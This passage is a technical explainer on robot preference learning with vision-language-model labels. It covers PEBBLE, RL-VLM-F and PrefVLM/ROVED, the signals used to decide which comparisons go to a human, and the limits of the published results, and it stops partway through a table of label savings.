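# Hybrid robot feedback: vision-language models that defer uncertain comparisons to humans

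## How robot preference labels can be divided between a model and a human

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a real or simulated robot from comparisons of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that scores the robot's behaviour at each moment, and engineers often struggle to write one. Rewarding a robot for opening a door, for example, requires a way to measure whether the door is open, and a careless formula rewards behaviour nobody wanted. In the preference-based approach, a person instead watches two short segments of behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from many of these picks, known as preference labels, to score behaviour in general. The robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is then trained to raise that score.

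A single comparison carries little information, so the method needs hundreds or thousands of them, which take people a lot of time to label. Since 2024, several research groups have instead used vision-language models (VLMs) to make the comparisons. These models, such as Gemini and GPT-5, take images and text as input and answer in text. A VLM labels faster and more cheaply than a person but makes more mistakes. Hybrid schemes keep the VLM's label where it looks reliable and send the other comparisons to a human, which is called deferral. Whether a hybrid scheme is worthwhile depends on how many human labels it saves and on whether the model's confidence is lower when its label is wrong.

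### The training loop

The loop runs as follows:

1. The robot acts under its current policy, and the program stores what happened.
2. The program draws two segments, σ⁰ and σ¹, from the store.
3. A judge, human or machine, labels the pair: the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal.
4. The program fits the reward model to all the labels so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to raise the reward model's score, and the loop starts again.

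Fitting the reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into the probability of winning a paired comparison. Write r(s, a) for the reward model's score when the robot takes action a in state s. The predicted probability that σ¹ beats σ⁰ is

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t r(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t r(s_t^1, a_t^1)}$$

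Only the difference between the two sums matters. If the scores of one segment add up to 2 and those of the other to 1, the higher one wins with probability 73%; if the sums are equal, the prediction is 50%. Training adjusts the network to make the cross-entropy loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\, y(0)\log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y(1)\log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \,\big]$$

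Here y is the label, which is (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. In the 73% case, the loss is 0.31 when the label agrees with the prediction and 1.31 when it contradicts it. A contradicting label therefore changes the network more than an agreeing one, which helps the reward model learn but also lets a wrong label mislead it. An unusually large loss can also be a sign that the label is wrong, and PrefVLM, the first hybrid scheme described below, bases its filter on this idea.

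### PEBBLE and the scripted teacher

*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) introduced the version of this loop that later work usually takes as its baseline. Before any labeling, the robot explores for 10,000 timesteps, rewarded for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that the first segments vary enough to be worth comparing. PEBBLE rescores all stored experience each time the reward model changes. This lets it use soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that reuses old data and would otherwise train on outdated scores. To choose pairs for labeling, PEBBLE normally samples a large batch and keeps those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50:50.

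With a label budget of 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE matched the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. A few experiments used human trainers, the authors themselves, who watched one-second clips for at most an hour. They taught a one-legged hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200.

Choosing pairs determines which ones get a label, and deferral determines who labels them, but the two interact. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for this kind of learning, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested PEBBLE on the four-legged robot. They found that choosing uncertain pairs produced more ties than other ways of choosing, but also better-trained robots. So the most useful pairs for training a reward model may well be hard to tell apart.

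In most of the PEBBLE experiments no human took part. The labels came from a scripted teacher, a program that adds up the simulator's true reward over each segment and returns the segment with the larger sum. It answers at once and costs nothing, and because the true reward is known, researchers can measure exactly how well the robot ended up doing. It also never makes a mistake, which no human can match. *B-Pref* therefore adds flawed versions:

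- one flips 10% of the labels at random;
- one draws its labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, and so errs mostly on close pairs;
- one declares a tie when the two sums are close;
- one skips pairs in which neither segment is any good;
- one gives more weight to the end of a segment than to its beginning.

*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy labels, uses much the same set of teachers. PEBBLE and an older algorithm coped well with ties and skipped pairs, but often did badly with the two teachers that give wrong labels, even at a 10% error rate.

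Even flawed scripted teachers label differently from people. *Preference Transformer* (2023) reports that existing methods did better with a scripted teacher than with real humans on some easy tasks. In a maze task, however, the human labelled a pair correctly by noticing which way the robot was heading, while the scripted teacher, which only added up rewards, did not. One baseline in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) performed much worse with scripted labels than with human ones, and the paper warns against treating the two as interchangeable. The warning also applies to hybrid schemes. If a scheme avoids 80% of its calls to a scripted teacher, we can still only guess how many hours of human work it would save.

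### RL-VLM-F: a model gives every label

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) have a VLM make all the comparisons. A person supplies only a phrase describing the goal, such as "to open the drawer". Each segment is a single image. The program draws two images at random and queries the VLM in two stages. In the analysis stage, the VLM describes both images and any difference between them with respect to the goal. In the labelling stage, it reads its analysis and replies with 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and -1 if the analysis is inconclusive or there is no difference. Wang and colleagues discard every pair labelled -1. They train a reward model on the remaining labels as in PEBBLE, which their code builds on.

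No human had to do the labeling, so the experiments could use many comparisons. There were up to 20,000 for each of three tasks with a simulated robot arm and 10,000 to 12,000 for most of the others. Cloth folding had only 500 because it used GPT-4V, which had a usage quota. The other six tasks used Gemini-Pro, which did poorly on cloth. On every task except cloth folding, the robots did as well as or better than robots trained on labels from the true reward. The researchers made the labeling easier on the three robot-arm tasks by making the arm invisible in the images, so that the VLM's comparisons would focus on the object.

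Wang and colleagues also checked the labels against the true reward, sorting the pairs into ten bins by the difference in task progress between the two images. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, and the shares of wrong labels and -1 answers fell. A pair's distinguishability is how easily a judge can tell which segment is better. If errors are concentrated in pairs with low distinguishability, a hybrid scheme has a fair chance of finding them with a signal that tracks difficulty. But people find these pairs hard too, so human labels may be less reliable on the pairs the scheme sends to them.

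Later, *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) kept the VLM's labels but trained the policy directly on them, in simulation and on a real robot arm. Other groups instead trained dedicated reward models, such as Robometer and RoboReward, on large collections of robot data. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts 114 methods for judging robot behaviour with foundation models.

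Results from Luu and colleagues give some idea of how much a human could add. Gemini's labels were right 69% to 81% of the time on four simulated manipulation tasks, which is two to three times the error rate of the 10% teacher in *B-Pref*. The comparison is rough because errors on close pairs probably do less harm than random flips. Policies trained on Gemini's labels succeeded in 70% of trials on average, compared with 78% for policies trained the same way on true labels. True labels raised the success rate by more than 18 percentage points for sweeping an object into a hole. For sliding a plate, Gemini's labels did marginally better than true labels, so perfect human labels would not have helped.

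### Signals for deciding what to defer

A hybrid scheme needs a number or flag that marks which comparisons should go to the human. The simplest is stated confidence, a percentage that the VLM is prompted to give with its answer. This works with any model, including those available only through a company's interface.

A VLM produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability it assigned to "0" rather than "1" can serve as its confidence. Users of proprietary models often can't see these probabilities, but where they can, token probability may be a much better signal than the confidence the model states. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared the two on the same predictions from two small open-weight models looking at degraded images. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is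 perfect separation of right answers from wrong ones, token probability scored as high as 0.99, while stated confidence from the same model stayed at chance. This was the best result from two small models, so it is not a safe guide to how well token probability would work for a large VLM comparing photographs of a gripper.

An intermediate method, described in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of "yes". The same paper reports that written-out reasoning makes VLMs overconfident. This is a problem for the two-stage prompt of RL-VLM-F, whose labelling stage works from text alone. A token probability taken at that stage would measure how strongly the written analysis favoured one image, even if the analysis was wrong.

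Agreement over repeated answers can be used to estimate a model's confidence without access to its internals. The program asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the most common answer comes up. Each repeat requires another query, and the scale is coarse because five repeats of a two-way question can give the most common answer only 3, 4 or 5 votes. A model that makes the same mistake every time also gets the highest possible score.

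In RL-VLM-F, the model abstains by labelling a pair -1. Wang and colleagues discarded those pairs, but a hybrid scheme could send them to a person instead. The label has no degrees, so if the model abstains on 300 pairs and the budget covers 200, nothing indicates which 200 to send. It also doesn't distinguish true ties, which need no human, from unsure answers, which do. In tests by Luu and colleagues, between 3% and 36% of Gemini's answers were "equal", depending on the task. Dropping them raised the success rate on all four tasks by one to five percentage points, which is about the size of the variation between training runs.

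A model's labels can also be unreliable when it never abstains. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators, including recent GPT, Claude and Gemini models, on videos of real robots. The way they were queried, none of the evaluators could report that the camera view was insufficient. When the views showed nothing of the task, most of the evaluators that compared two observations still reported progress.

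The remaining signal is disagreement with another model. The program gets a second label from a different source and defers when the two labels conflict. The second source can be another VLM, a vision-language embedding model (a smaller model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a sentence but writes no text), or the reward model that is still in training. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares an embedding model's labels with the reward model's predictions and sends disputed pairs to an "oracle", which may be a human or a large VLM. This signal misses errors that both sources share. A reward model trained on a labeller's systematic mistakes will come to agree with them, so the program will not defer those pairs.

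### Why the ranking of errors matters more than calibration

Suppose a VLM labels 1,000 comparisons and gets 80% right, near the top of the range that Luu and colleagues measured. That leaves 200 wrong labels. A human gets 95% right but has time for only 200 comparisons. How much the human improves the labels depends on which 200 comparisons the scheme picks.

| Which 200 go to the human | VLM errors among them | VLM errors left | Human errors | Wrong labels in total |
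|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no deferral) | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| A random 200 | 40 | 160 | 10 | 170 |
| 200 picked by a useful signal | 120 | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| 200 picked by a perfect signal | 200 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 picked by a misleading signal | 0 | 200 | 10 | 210 |

The human labels 200 comparisons in every row but the first. If those are picked at random, they contain the model's errors at the average rate, and labeling them reduces the number of wrong labels by only 30. If the 200 contain 120 of the model's errors, 90 wrong labels remain. Reaching 90 by random checking would take about 733 human labels, because each removes 0.15 errors on average. If the signal selects only comparisons the VLM got right, slightly more labels end up wrong than with no human at all. Routing therefore beats random checking only if the signal ranks the model's wrong answers below its right ones.

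This property, error ranking, is different from calibration. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The VLM in the example could likewise give all 1,000 labels 80% confidence. The scheme would then be picking labels for the human at random again, leaving 170 wrong.

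Conversely, a poorly calibrated signal can still be useful for choosing which comparisons to send to the human. Halving every confidence value of the useful signal in the table ruins its calibration but preserves the order, so the same 200 comparisons go to the human and the same 90 errors remain. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) makes the same point about two standard measures of selective answering, which are unaffected by any change of scale that preserves order. Calibration does matter when there is no fixed budget and the scheme has to determine whether one more question is worth asking. The section on failure diagnosis covers that calculation.

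Error ranking is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties. A random ordering scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prioritizes AUROC over calibration measures because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement counts are coarse, but neither problem necessarily harms the ranking. Calibration can even worsen while AUROC improves. In the tests on semantic-level reward, one language model had a slightly larger calibration error after extra training than its base model (0.186 against 0.173) but a slightly better AUROC (0.767 against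 0.747).

The useful signal in the table has an AUROC of 0.75 when scored only on whether each comparison was kept or deferred. This is typical of language models answering factual questions, for which Yona and colleagues found that most published values were between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and withholds answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.71, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 it still withholds about 28%, and the share falls below 5% only when the AUROC is at least 0.95. In a hybrid scheme, withheld answers go to the human, who would spend much of the time confirming labels that were already right, as with 80 of the 200 deferred comparisons in the example. Yona and colleagues' figures come from text questions, and results on robot images could be better or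 worse.

The example generously assumes that the human labels 95% of the deferred comparisons correctly. A good uncertainty signal will tend to defer close pairs, which are harder for the human as well. If the human gets only 85% of them right, the total rises from 90 wrong labels to 110. With a scripted teacher, which gets all of them right, the total would be 80.

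## PrefVLM: sending disputed comparisons to a human

PrefVLM trains a simulated robot arm mostly on labels from a vision-language model, and asks a human to judge a comparison when a second model's prediction strongly contradicts the label. In *Preference VLM*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025) found that PrefVLM did as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE did with 2,000.

The vision-language model labels every pair of segments, and the reward model, which is still learning from those labels, checks them. If the reward model's prediction matches a label or differs only mildly, the program keeps the label. If the prediction strongly contradicts the label, the program may send the pair to a human. If the reward model gives the label almost no chance of being right, the program reverses the label without human review.

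Despite its name, PrefVLM gets its automatic labels from LIV, a vision-language embedding model, so LIV can't output a confidence level or abstain as Gemini did in RL-VLM-F.

### How LIV labels a pair

In *LIV*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) further trained CLIP on 90,000 short videos of people working in kitchens, each with a sentence describing the action. The videos contained no robots. One part of the training matches each sentence with the last frame of its video, and another teaches the model to represent frames as closer to the last frame as the action proceeds. As a result, a frame's score against the sentence should rise as the task nears completion. But only the last frames are directly linked to the text, so scores for half-finished movements may be less reliable.

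LIV converts the task sentence l, such as "Push and close a drawer", into a list of numbers F_L(l), and the camera image o_t into another list F_I(o_t). The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$r_t = \frac{\langle F_L(l),\, F_I(o_t)\rangle}{\|F_L(l)\|\,\|F_I(o_t)\|}$$

PrefVLM adds up the scores over the 50 frames of each segment, and the segment with the higher sum wins. (The formula in the 2025 paper gives the win to the lower sum. This looks like a misprint, and the 2026 version of the paper corrects it.)

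The label doesn't record how close the result was. Sums of 15.01 and 15.00 produce the same label as sums of 20 and 10.

These labels contain many errors. When Ghosh and colleagues plotted LIV's score over an expert demonstration of opening a door, it tracked the robot's progress only roughly. *FuRL* (2024), a method for training robots on such scores, calls this problem "fuzzy" rewards. LIV's scores became more useful there too after some adaptation to the task.

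### Where the thresholds come from

PrefVLM takes its filter from *RIME*, which uses it to clean up labels from an unreliable teacher. The filter relies on the common finding that neural networks learn general patterns in their training data before they memorize individual errors, so wrong labels tend to have a higher loss than right ones early in training.

LIV's labels always have a winner, so the loss on a label is −ln p, where p is the probability that the reward model gives to that winner. Both papers write their formulas using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals −ln p when a label has a clear winner.

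To find a threshold, suppose that no correct label has a loss above some value ρ. The reward model then gives the true winner of every pair a probability of at least e^(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − e^(−ρ) for the loser. A wrong label names the loser as the winner, so its loss is at least

$$-\ln\left(1 - e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

The approximation is good when ρ is small. At ρ = 0.2, for example, the exact value is 1.708 and the approximate value is 1.709. Any label with a loss below this must be correct, provided the assumption about ρ holds.

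In practice, nobody knows which labels are correct, so the program sets ρ to the highest loss among the labels it used in the previous round. This leaves out correct labels that the filter rejected, and the guarantee fails if any of them has a loss higher than ρ. *RIME* warns that methods of this kind accumulate errors when they select the wrong labels.

The threshold also includes an allowance for change. As the robot learns, it behaves in ways the reward model hasn't seen before, and even correct labels can then have a high loss. The full thresholds are

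$$\tau_{\text{lower}} = -\ln\rho + \alpha\rho + \beta s, \qquad \tau_{\text{upper}} = 3\ln 10 \approx 6.91$$

Here s is the standard deviation of the losses, and β falls steadily from 3 to 1, so the filter is most tolerant at the start. The theory allows any α up to 0.5, and both papers use 0.5. PrefVLM adopts all of these settings unchanged.

The two thresholds divide the labels into three groups:

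- **Keep.** If the loss is below the lower threshold, the reward model trains on LIV's label.
- **Flip.** If the loss is above the upper threshold, the reward model trains on the opposite label.
- **Defer.** If the loss is in between, the pair is eligible for a human. The program draws a random sample of these pairs, as many as the budget allows, and leaves the rest out of that round of training.

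Deferral is PrefVLM's addition to *RIME*, which leaves out the middle group. In PrefVLM's pseudo-code, the program sorts all stored labels again whenever it updates the reward model, so a label it leaves out in one round can return in a later one.

Flipping helped in the original tests. In a button-pressing task where 30% of the labels were wrong at random, the full *RIME* method succeeded in 80% of trials, compared with 51% without flipping and 35% with flipping but no lower threshold. These are averages over five runs that varied a lot, with standard deviations of 24 to 30 percentage points.

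### A worked example

Suppose that ρ = 0.2, α = 0.5, β = 1 and s = 0.5. The lower threshold is then

$$-\ln 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.61 + 0.10 + 0.50 = 2.21$$

A loss of 2.21 corresponds to a probability of e^(−2.21), or about 11%. The upper threshold of 6.91 corresponds to 0.1%. The table shows what happens to labels at different probabilities.

| Probability the reward model gives to LIV's winner | Loss | What the program does |
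|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | Keeps the label |
| 50% | 0.69 | Keeps the label |
| 27% | 1.31 | Keeps the label |
| 5% | 3.00 | May send the pair to a human |
| 1% | 4.61 | May send the pair to a human |
| 0.05% | 7.60 | Flips the label |

So a human can see a pair only if the reward model assigns a probability of at least 89% to LIV being wrong. This requirement is stricter early in training. With β = 3 and the other values unchanged, the lower threshold is 3.21, so the program keeps any label to which the reward model assigns a probability above 4%.

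The thresholds can also move quickly between rounds. In the example, the program might keep a label with a loss of 2.2. If training doesn't bring that loss down, ρ becomes 2.2 in the next round, and the lower threshold drops to 0.81. The program then keeps only labels with a probability above 44%. A few labels whose loss stays high can therefore make the filter much stricter and make many more pairs eligible for human review.

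Only a narrow range of disagreement between the reward model and LIV sends a comparison to a human. The reward model gives each of a segment's 50 steps a score between −1 and 1. The probability of LIV's winner falls below 11% when the reward model scores the other segment higher by an average of just 0.04 per step. At 0.14 per step, the probability drops below 0.1% and the label flips. If a reward model's scores are widely spread, many of its disagreements with LIV will flip the label without going to a human.

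### What the filter treats as uncertain

In the example, the reward model gives the answer it favors a probability between 89% and 99.9% on every pair in the middle group. When it gives each answer a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69 and the program keeps LIV's label. The formula therefore does not match Ghosh and colleagues' description of the group as "uncertain" pairs that both models struggle to label.

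This result isn't specific to the chosen numbers. With α = 0.5, the first two terms of the lower threshold add up to at least 0.31 for any ρ. Since β is at least 1, the program keeps every 50:50 pair as long as the standard deviation of the losses is above 0.39. An undecided pair can reach a human only when the standard deviation is lower than that and ρ lies in a middle range.

PrefVLM therefore treats a comparison as uncertain when two models disagree, regardless of LIV's own confidence. The difference between LIV's two sums would be an obvious measure of that confidence, but the program discards the sums once it has the label. When the reward model favors neither option, LIV's label alone decides the comparison, even if LIV's sums were almost equal.

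Disagreement is still useful for choosing which comparisons to send to a human. When the two models prefer different segments, at least one of them is wrong unless the segments are equally good, so the human's answer corrects an error. If the human agrees with the reward model, LIV can learn from the answer. If the human agrees with LIV, the answer changes the reward model a lot, because the reward model had given that answer a probability of 11% or less.

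Choosing pairs by disagreement may also give the human easier comparisons than choosing them by difficulty. PrefVLM keeps the pairs that the reward model scores most closely and defers those with a clear gap between their scores. If the reward model is right about the gap, a person should be able to see the difference too.

The experiments don't show whether disagreement ranks LIV's errors well. Ghosh and colleagues report how often the trained robots succeeded, but not how many of LIV's labels were wrong in each of the three groups, which is needed to estimate the AUROC.

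### Retraining LIV on the human labels

The human labels train the reward model and also improve LIV. Ghosh and colleagues leave the original LIV model unchanged and add a small network to each of its outputs, one for the sentence and one for the image. The new score is the cosine similarity of the two adapted outputs. Training only these small networks takes far less data than retraining all of LIV.

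Two losses train the small networks. The first is the ordinary preference loss, applied to the human labels. The program puts the sums of the adapted scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the networks to make the human's choice more probable. This step computes a probability, based on LIV's scores, that one segment is better, which is the kind of confidence the filter does not use.

The other loss needs no human. Known as an inverse-dynamics loss, it trains the program to work out what the robot did from what the camera saw:

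$$\left\| f(z_t,\, z_{t+1}) - a_t \right\|^2$$

Here z_t and z_{t+1} are the adapted outputs for two consecutive images, f is another small network, and a_t is the action that the robot took between them. The action is four numbers that control the arm and its gripper, and the program has already stored it. The prediction can succeed only if the adapted outputs preserve small changes in the arm's position. Training a model on kitchen videos does not specifically teach it to preserve these changes.

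Without the inverse-dynamics loss, the robot's success rate rose at first and then fell. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the human labels come from early, clumsy behaviour, and that LIV scored the later, better behaviour poorly. They credit the extra loss with letting LIV adapt as the robot improves. In their pseudo-code, however, all retraining of LIV stops once the human labels have run out. If the experiments followed the pseudo-code, LIV was no longer learning by then, so the loss must have helped mainly by making its scores more reliable on new behaviour.

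Retraining LIV also doesn't correct old labels. In the pseudo-code, LIV labels each pair once, when the program draws it, and that label stays in the store. The improved LIV labels only new pairs, so the filter still has to find the old mistakes.

To check the effect of retraining, Ghosh and colleagues used LIV to score five expert demonstrations each of opening a door and closing a drawer. After retraining, LIV's scores followed the robot's progress more closely and no longer dropped abruptly near the end.

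### Results on five tasks

The experiments used five tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Four were opening a door, closing a drawer, opening a window and closing a window. The paper's main text lists the fifth as opening a drawer, but the appendix lists it as closing a door. Each method ran five times, each with a different random seed.

On every task, PrefVLM with a budget of 1,000 human labels per run matched PEBBLE with 2,000 labels and beat PEBBLE with 1,000. Its success rate also rose faster than PEBBLE's as the budget grew.

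Each run could use up to 30,000 labels, of which 1,000 came from humans, so there were as many as 29 LIV labels for every human label. The first 250 human labels went to the reward model and LIV's new networks before the sorting began, so the program deferred at most 750 comparisons because of a disagreement.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LIV without any human labels. They trained one set of robots directly on LIV's scores and another on its preference labels, and neither achieved meaningful success. Adding the filter to LIV's labels also failed. The reward model had learned from bad labels, so using it to identify bad labels made the errors worse.

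In *RIME*, by contrast, the same thresholds worked well even with 30% wrong labels. Those errors were random flips, which have no pattern for the reward model to learn. *RIME* also first trained its reward model to predict how novel a state is, and without this step the success rate in the button-pressing test fell from 80% to 65%. PrefVLM's description includes no such step. Its reward model gets its early training from the 250 human labels, so removing them also removes the training that the filter depends on.

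It is less clear how much of the saving comes from choosing the right pairs, because a version of PrefVLM that sent random pairs to the human also beat PEBBLE at equal budgets. The section on ROVED, the larger 2026 evaluation of the scheme, covers this comparison.

The adapted LIV was also useful on related tasks. Ghosh and colleagues adapted it to closing a door and then used it for closing a drawer. They also adapted it to closing a window and then used it for opening one. On the new task, PrefVLM matched PEBBLE with 75% fewer human labels (500 instead of 2,000). That figure leaves out the labels for the first task. If the first task took the usual 1,000, PrefVLM needed 1,500 labels for both tasks, about 63% fewer than PEBBLE's 4,000.

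### Errors that both models share

The filter misses any mistake that the reward model has learned from LIV. Suppose LIV gives high scores to images in which the gripper covers the door handle, whether or not the door is moving. Its labels then favour segments in which the arm hovers in front of the handle over segments in which the door has opened slightly. With enough of these labels, the reward model learns to reward hovering. The next time LIV labels such a pair in favour of hovering, the reward model might give that label a probability of 90%. The loss is then 0.11, so the program keeps the wrong label and doesn't send the pair to a human.

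Flipping can make this worse. After some retraining, LIV might correctly rate the segment with the open door higher. If the reward model already assigns a 99.95% probability to hovering being better, the loss on the correct label is 7.6, so the program reverses the label and trains the reward model on the mistake again.

The two models have different inputs, which gives the check some independence. LIV receives camera images, and the reward model receives 39 numbers describing the simulation's state, such as object positions. A mistake that depends on something visible only in the images, such as a shadow, would be hard for the reward model to copy. But the reward model can learn from the numbers when the gripper covers the handle, because that depends on the gripper's position.

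Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much damage such errors can do. They used the *RIME* filter without human deferral and corrupted a fixed share of a scripted teacher's labels. In one condition the errors were random. In another, which they call adversarial, they put the errors on the pairs where the reward model already favoured the wrong answer most strongly, so the wrong labels had a low loss.

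Adversarial errors did more harm than random ones on all three Meta-World robot-arm tasks. With 20% of the labels wrong, the average return (the total true reward per episode) was 346 with adversarial errors and 1,331 with random ones for sweeping an object into a hole, 869 and 2,616 for hammering, and 2,196 and 3,395 for pressing a button. For a simulated two-legged walker, however, returns were higher with adversarial errors at every error rate tested. Each figure is an average of five runs with a large spread, but the direction was consistent on the arm tasks, the kind that PrefVLM was built for.

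Real VLMs' errors also follow a pattern. Li and colleagues had three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL compare images from two tasks. In the simpler task, balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest model got 46% of the labels wrong, but the robot trained on its labels did far better than one trained on labels with the same share of random errors. Most of the mistakes involved nearly identical images, where a wrong label does little harm. In the other task, pushing a ball into a goal, even the largest model was wrong 30% of the time. In one image, the model took a ball that was already in the goal to be out of view. If a labeller regularly fails to recognise a finished task, the reward model could learn to give no reward for finishing.

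One proposed remedy is to use more than one reward model. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) argue in *TREND* that a single model can be biased in judging which labels are wrong, and that its errors then build up. They train three reward models side by side. Each selects the 60% of labels on which it has the lowest loss and passes them to the next model for training. In a hammering task with 40% random errors, this worked better than training each model on the labels it selected itself.

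Huang and colleagues also tried the method on labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the task was opening a drawer, 36% of these labels were wrong. The robot succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with about 20% when it learned from the same kind of labels without filtering. But the method also used a few expert demonstrations, and adding one demonstration to the unfiltered version raised its success rate to about 40%. For hammering and pressing a button, where up to half of Gemini's labels were wrong, the method performed poorly.

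Three reward models that learn from the same labeller can all pick up the same consistent mistake. Correcting it takes information from elsewhere, such as the demonstrations that Huang and colleagues used or PrefVLM's human labels. But PrefVLM uses most of its human labels on pairs where the two models already disagree. The exception is the first 250 labels, which are chosen without the filter. They can expose a shared mistake only if it shows up in the robot's early, mostly aimless behaviour. A mistake about nearly finished tasks probably wouldn't show up there, because the robot hasn't yet come close to finishing one. Later in training, sending the human a few random pairs that the filter kept would be a simple safeguard.

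### Who gave the human labels

Ghosh and colleagues refer to "human feedback" throughout the paper but never say who gave it. They don't mention recruiting anyone, and they don't report what instructions the labellers had, how long the work took or how often two people agreed.

People are unlikely to have given the labels, because there were so many. The main comparison includes PrefVLM and its random version, each with 1,000 labels, and PEBBLE with 1,000 and with 2,000, for a total of 5,000 labels per task and seed. The robot behaves differently in every run, so labels from one run can't be reused in another, and five tasks with five seeds each require 125,000 comparisons. At 200 comparisons an hour, roughly the pace of the human trainers in the PEBBLE experiments, this would take 625 hours. A scripted teacher, standard in work that builds on PEBBLE, is much more likely. In the 2026 version,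 Ghosh and colleagues changed "human" to the broader "oracle", but they still don't say who or what answered in the main tests.

If a scripted teacher provided the labels, they were all correct, and PrefVLM depends on correct labels more than PEBBLE does. PrefVLM trains the reward model on every human label without filtering and also uses those labels to retrain LIV. A human mistake would therefore affect both models and could create the kind of shared error that the filter can't detect.

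People can make many mistakes when labeling comparisons. In an experiment reported in *RIME*, five students with no background in robotics compared clips of a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to learn a backflip. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels contradicted a reward function written by experts. The robot still learned the backflip, but in that experiment the filter screened the students' own labels. People would probably make fewer mistakes on PrefVLM's tasks, because judging whether a drawer is closed is easier than judging half a backflip. Until someone tests the scheme with real people, the halving of human labels is best understood as half as many calls to a teacher that is probably never wrong.

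## ROVED: how many human labels the scheme saves

Ghosh and colleagues presented ROVED, a developed version of PrefVLM, at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026. The method is nearly the same. LIV labels every pair, the filter keeps, flips or defers each label, and the human's answers to deferred pairs also retrain LIV. The evaluation is larger, with eight tasks instead of five, more competing methods, and label budgets that vary by task. ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer human labels, and with up to 90% fewer when it reused a version of LIV adapted to a related task. These percentages depend heavily on which PEBBLE budgets the researchers used for comparison, and only part of the saving comes from sending the right pairs to the human.

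### How the experiments worked

The eight Meta-World tasks were opening and closing a door, a drawer and a window (six tasks), pressing a button, and sweeping an object into a hole. Each method ran five times on each task, with different random seeds. The "oracle" is again the human or VLM that answers the deferred comparisons.

The robot first explores for 6,000 steps. The oracle then labels 250 pairs, as in PrefVLM. After that, the program repeats the same round every 3,000 steps:

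1. It draws 128 new pairs of 50-step segments, and LIV labels them.
2. It adds these labels to the store and runs the filter on the whole store.
3. It sends up to 32 pairs from the filter's middle group to the oracle.
4. It retrains the reward model and LIV.

The 32 pairs can come from anywhere in the store, including earlier rounds. In a run with 1,000 oracle labels, 750 remain after the initial set, and the program can use them up in 24 rounds, or 72,000 steps. A budget of 5,000 lasts at least 149 rounds.

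In the 2025 pseudo-code, Ghosh and colleagues capped deferral at 5% of each batch instead of 25%. With batches of 128, that would be about six pairs a round, or about 1,500 pairs by the time a run reached its limit of 30,000 labels. The larger budgets in the 2026 tests therefore needed the higher cap.

Ghosh and colleagues do not fully explain what happens once the oracle's budget runs out. They state that the reward model trains on 30,000 labels in total, with LIV supplying all those that the oracle does not. But they also write that the procedure repeats until either budget runs out, which would end a run with 1,000 oracle labels at about 3,300 labels. The 30,000 figure is more likely, because LIV continues alone in the 2025 pseudo-code. The oracle would then supply about 3% of the labels in such a run, rather than 30%.

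Ghosh and colleagues also write that LIV becomes "increasingly selective in querying" as it learns. The experiments can't show this, because they fixed the number of queries in advance. Unless the middle group holds fewer than 32 pairs, the program makes as many queries in a late round as in an early one.

### Savings by task

On most tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with about half as many labels. The savings were larger on the harder tasks: 63.5% for pressing a button, 66.6% for sweeping and 80% for opening a drawer. On their project page, Ghosh and colleagues give label counts for four of the tasks. They list two label budgets for PEBBLE, a middle one and a large one, and calculate the published savings from the large one.

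| Task | ROVED | PEBBLE, middle budget | PEBBLE, large budget | Saving against the middle budget | Saving against the large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a door | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% | 50% |
| Closing a window | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% | 50% |
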